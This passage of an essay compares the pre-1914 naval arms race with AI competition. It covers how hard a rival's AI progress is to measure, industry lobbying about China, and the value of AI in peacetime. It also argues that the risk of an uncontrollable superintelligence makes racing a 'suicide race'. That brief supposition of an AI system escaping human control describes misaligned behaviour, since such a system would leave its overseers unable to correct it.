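British attachés could count German slips and keels, and Germany published the number of ships it meant to build. A rival's progress in AI is much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI models are imprecise and often wrong, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. The Admiralty badly overestimated the German fleet of 1912 even though it could count the ships, so forecasts of a rival's AI deserve even less trust. An agreement on AI would also need more intrusive inspection than one on battleships, which is why Amodei puts evaluators first.

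Private companies also have a different role. Krupp and Vickers made guns and ships, but governments decided how many to buy. AI companies decide what to build and pay for it with money from customers and investors. A company that slows down alone may lose both, whatever its government wants. AI companies also have a stake in what officials believe about China, as Vickers and Coventry did in what the Admiralty believed about Germany. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. Ferguson reports that one political group, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI, has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority.

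AI is also useful in peacetime. Churchill compared the naval powers to manufacturers who scrapped their machinery every year without making more profit. AI companies, by contrast, sell more with each new model, and Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A pause in AI would therefore give up more benefits than a naval holiday would have.

The frontrunner's argument is stronger for AI than for battleships in one respect. Britain stood to lose the value of its older fleet, whereas an AI company expects to replace its best model soon anyway and can use the same chips to train the next one. S in the earlier calculation is therefore very small, and the choice depends mostly on whether provoking a rival would be worse than coming second.

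The greatest difference is the risk of losing control, because no navy had to worry that its own battleships would turn on it. In 1905 Britain was safer with a new ship in British hands than in German ones, but it makes little difference who first builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. Mateusz quotes a critic who calls such a competition a "suicide race", because both sides lose once either finishes. The risk gives rivals a reason to go slowly and to share what they know. Britain would never have helped Germany to build a better battleship, but the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share alignment research for the same reason.

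### Do historical analogies mislead?

Some writers think that such differences make the old arms races a poor guide to AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, urges military leaders to treat competition over AGI as a contest for the future of civilisation rather than an extension of existing arms races. Writers can also use an analogy to present a choice they have already made as a lesson of history. Aschenbrenner and Ferguson both draw on the history of nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win and Ferguson that it should seek arms control. Prasad and Welch drew a conclusion from the naval race using the wrong ship figures.

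Leaving out history would not help, because the frontrunner's argument already relies on it. People who call AI a race or ask for a new Manhattan Project are using a historical analogy, and they should at least get the history right. A past case can also test an argument without predicting how the next case will end. German design papers let historians check whether Germany was going to build a dreadnought anyway. Nobody outside the Chinese government and Chinese companies can yet check China's plans for superintelligence, so anyone who says China will build it regardless is making a forecast without having seen those plans.
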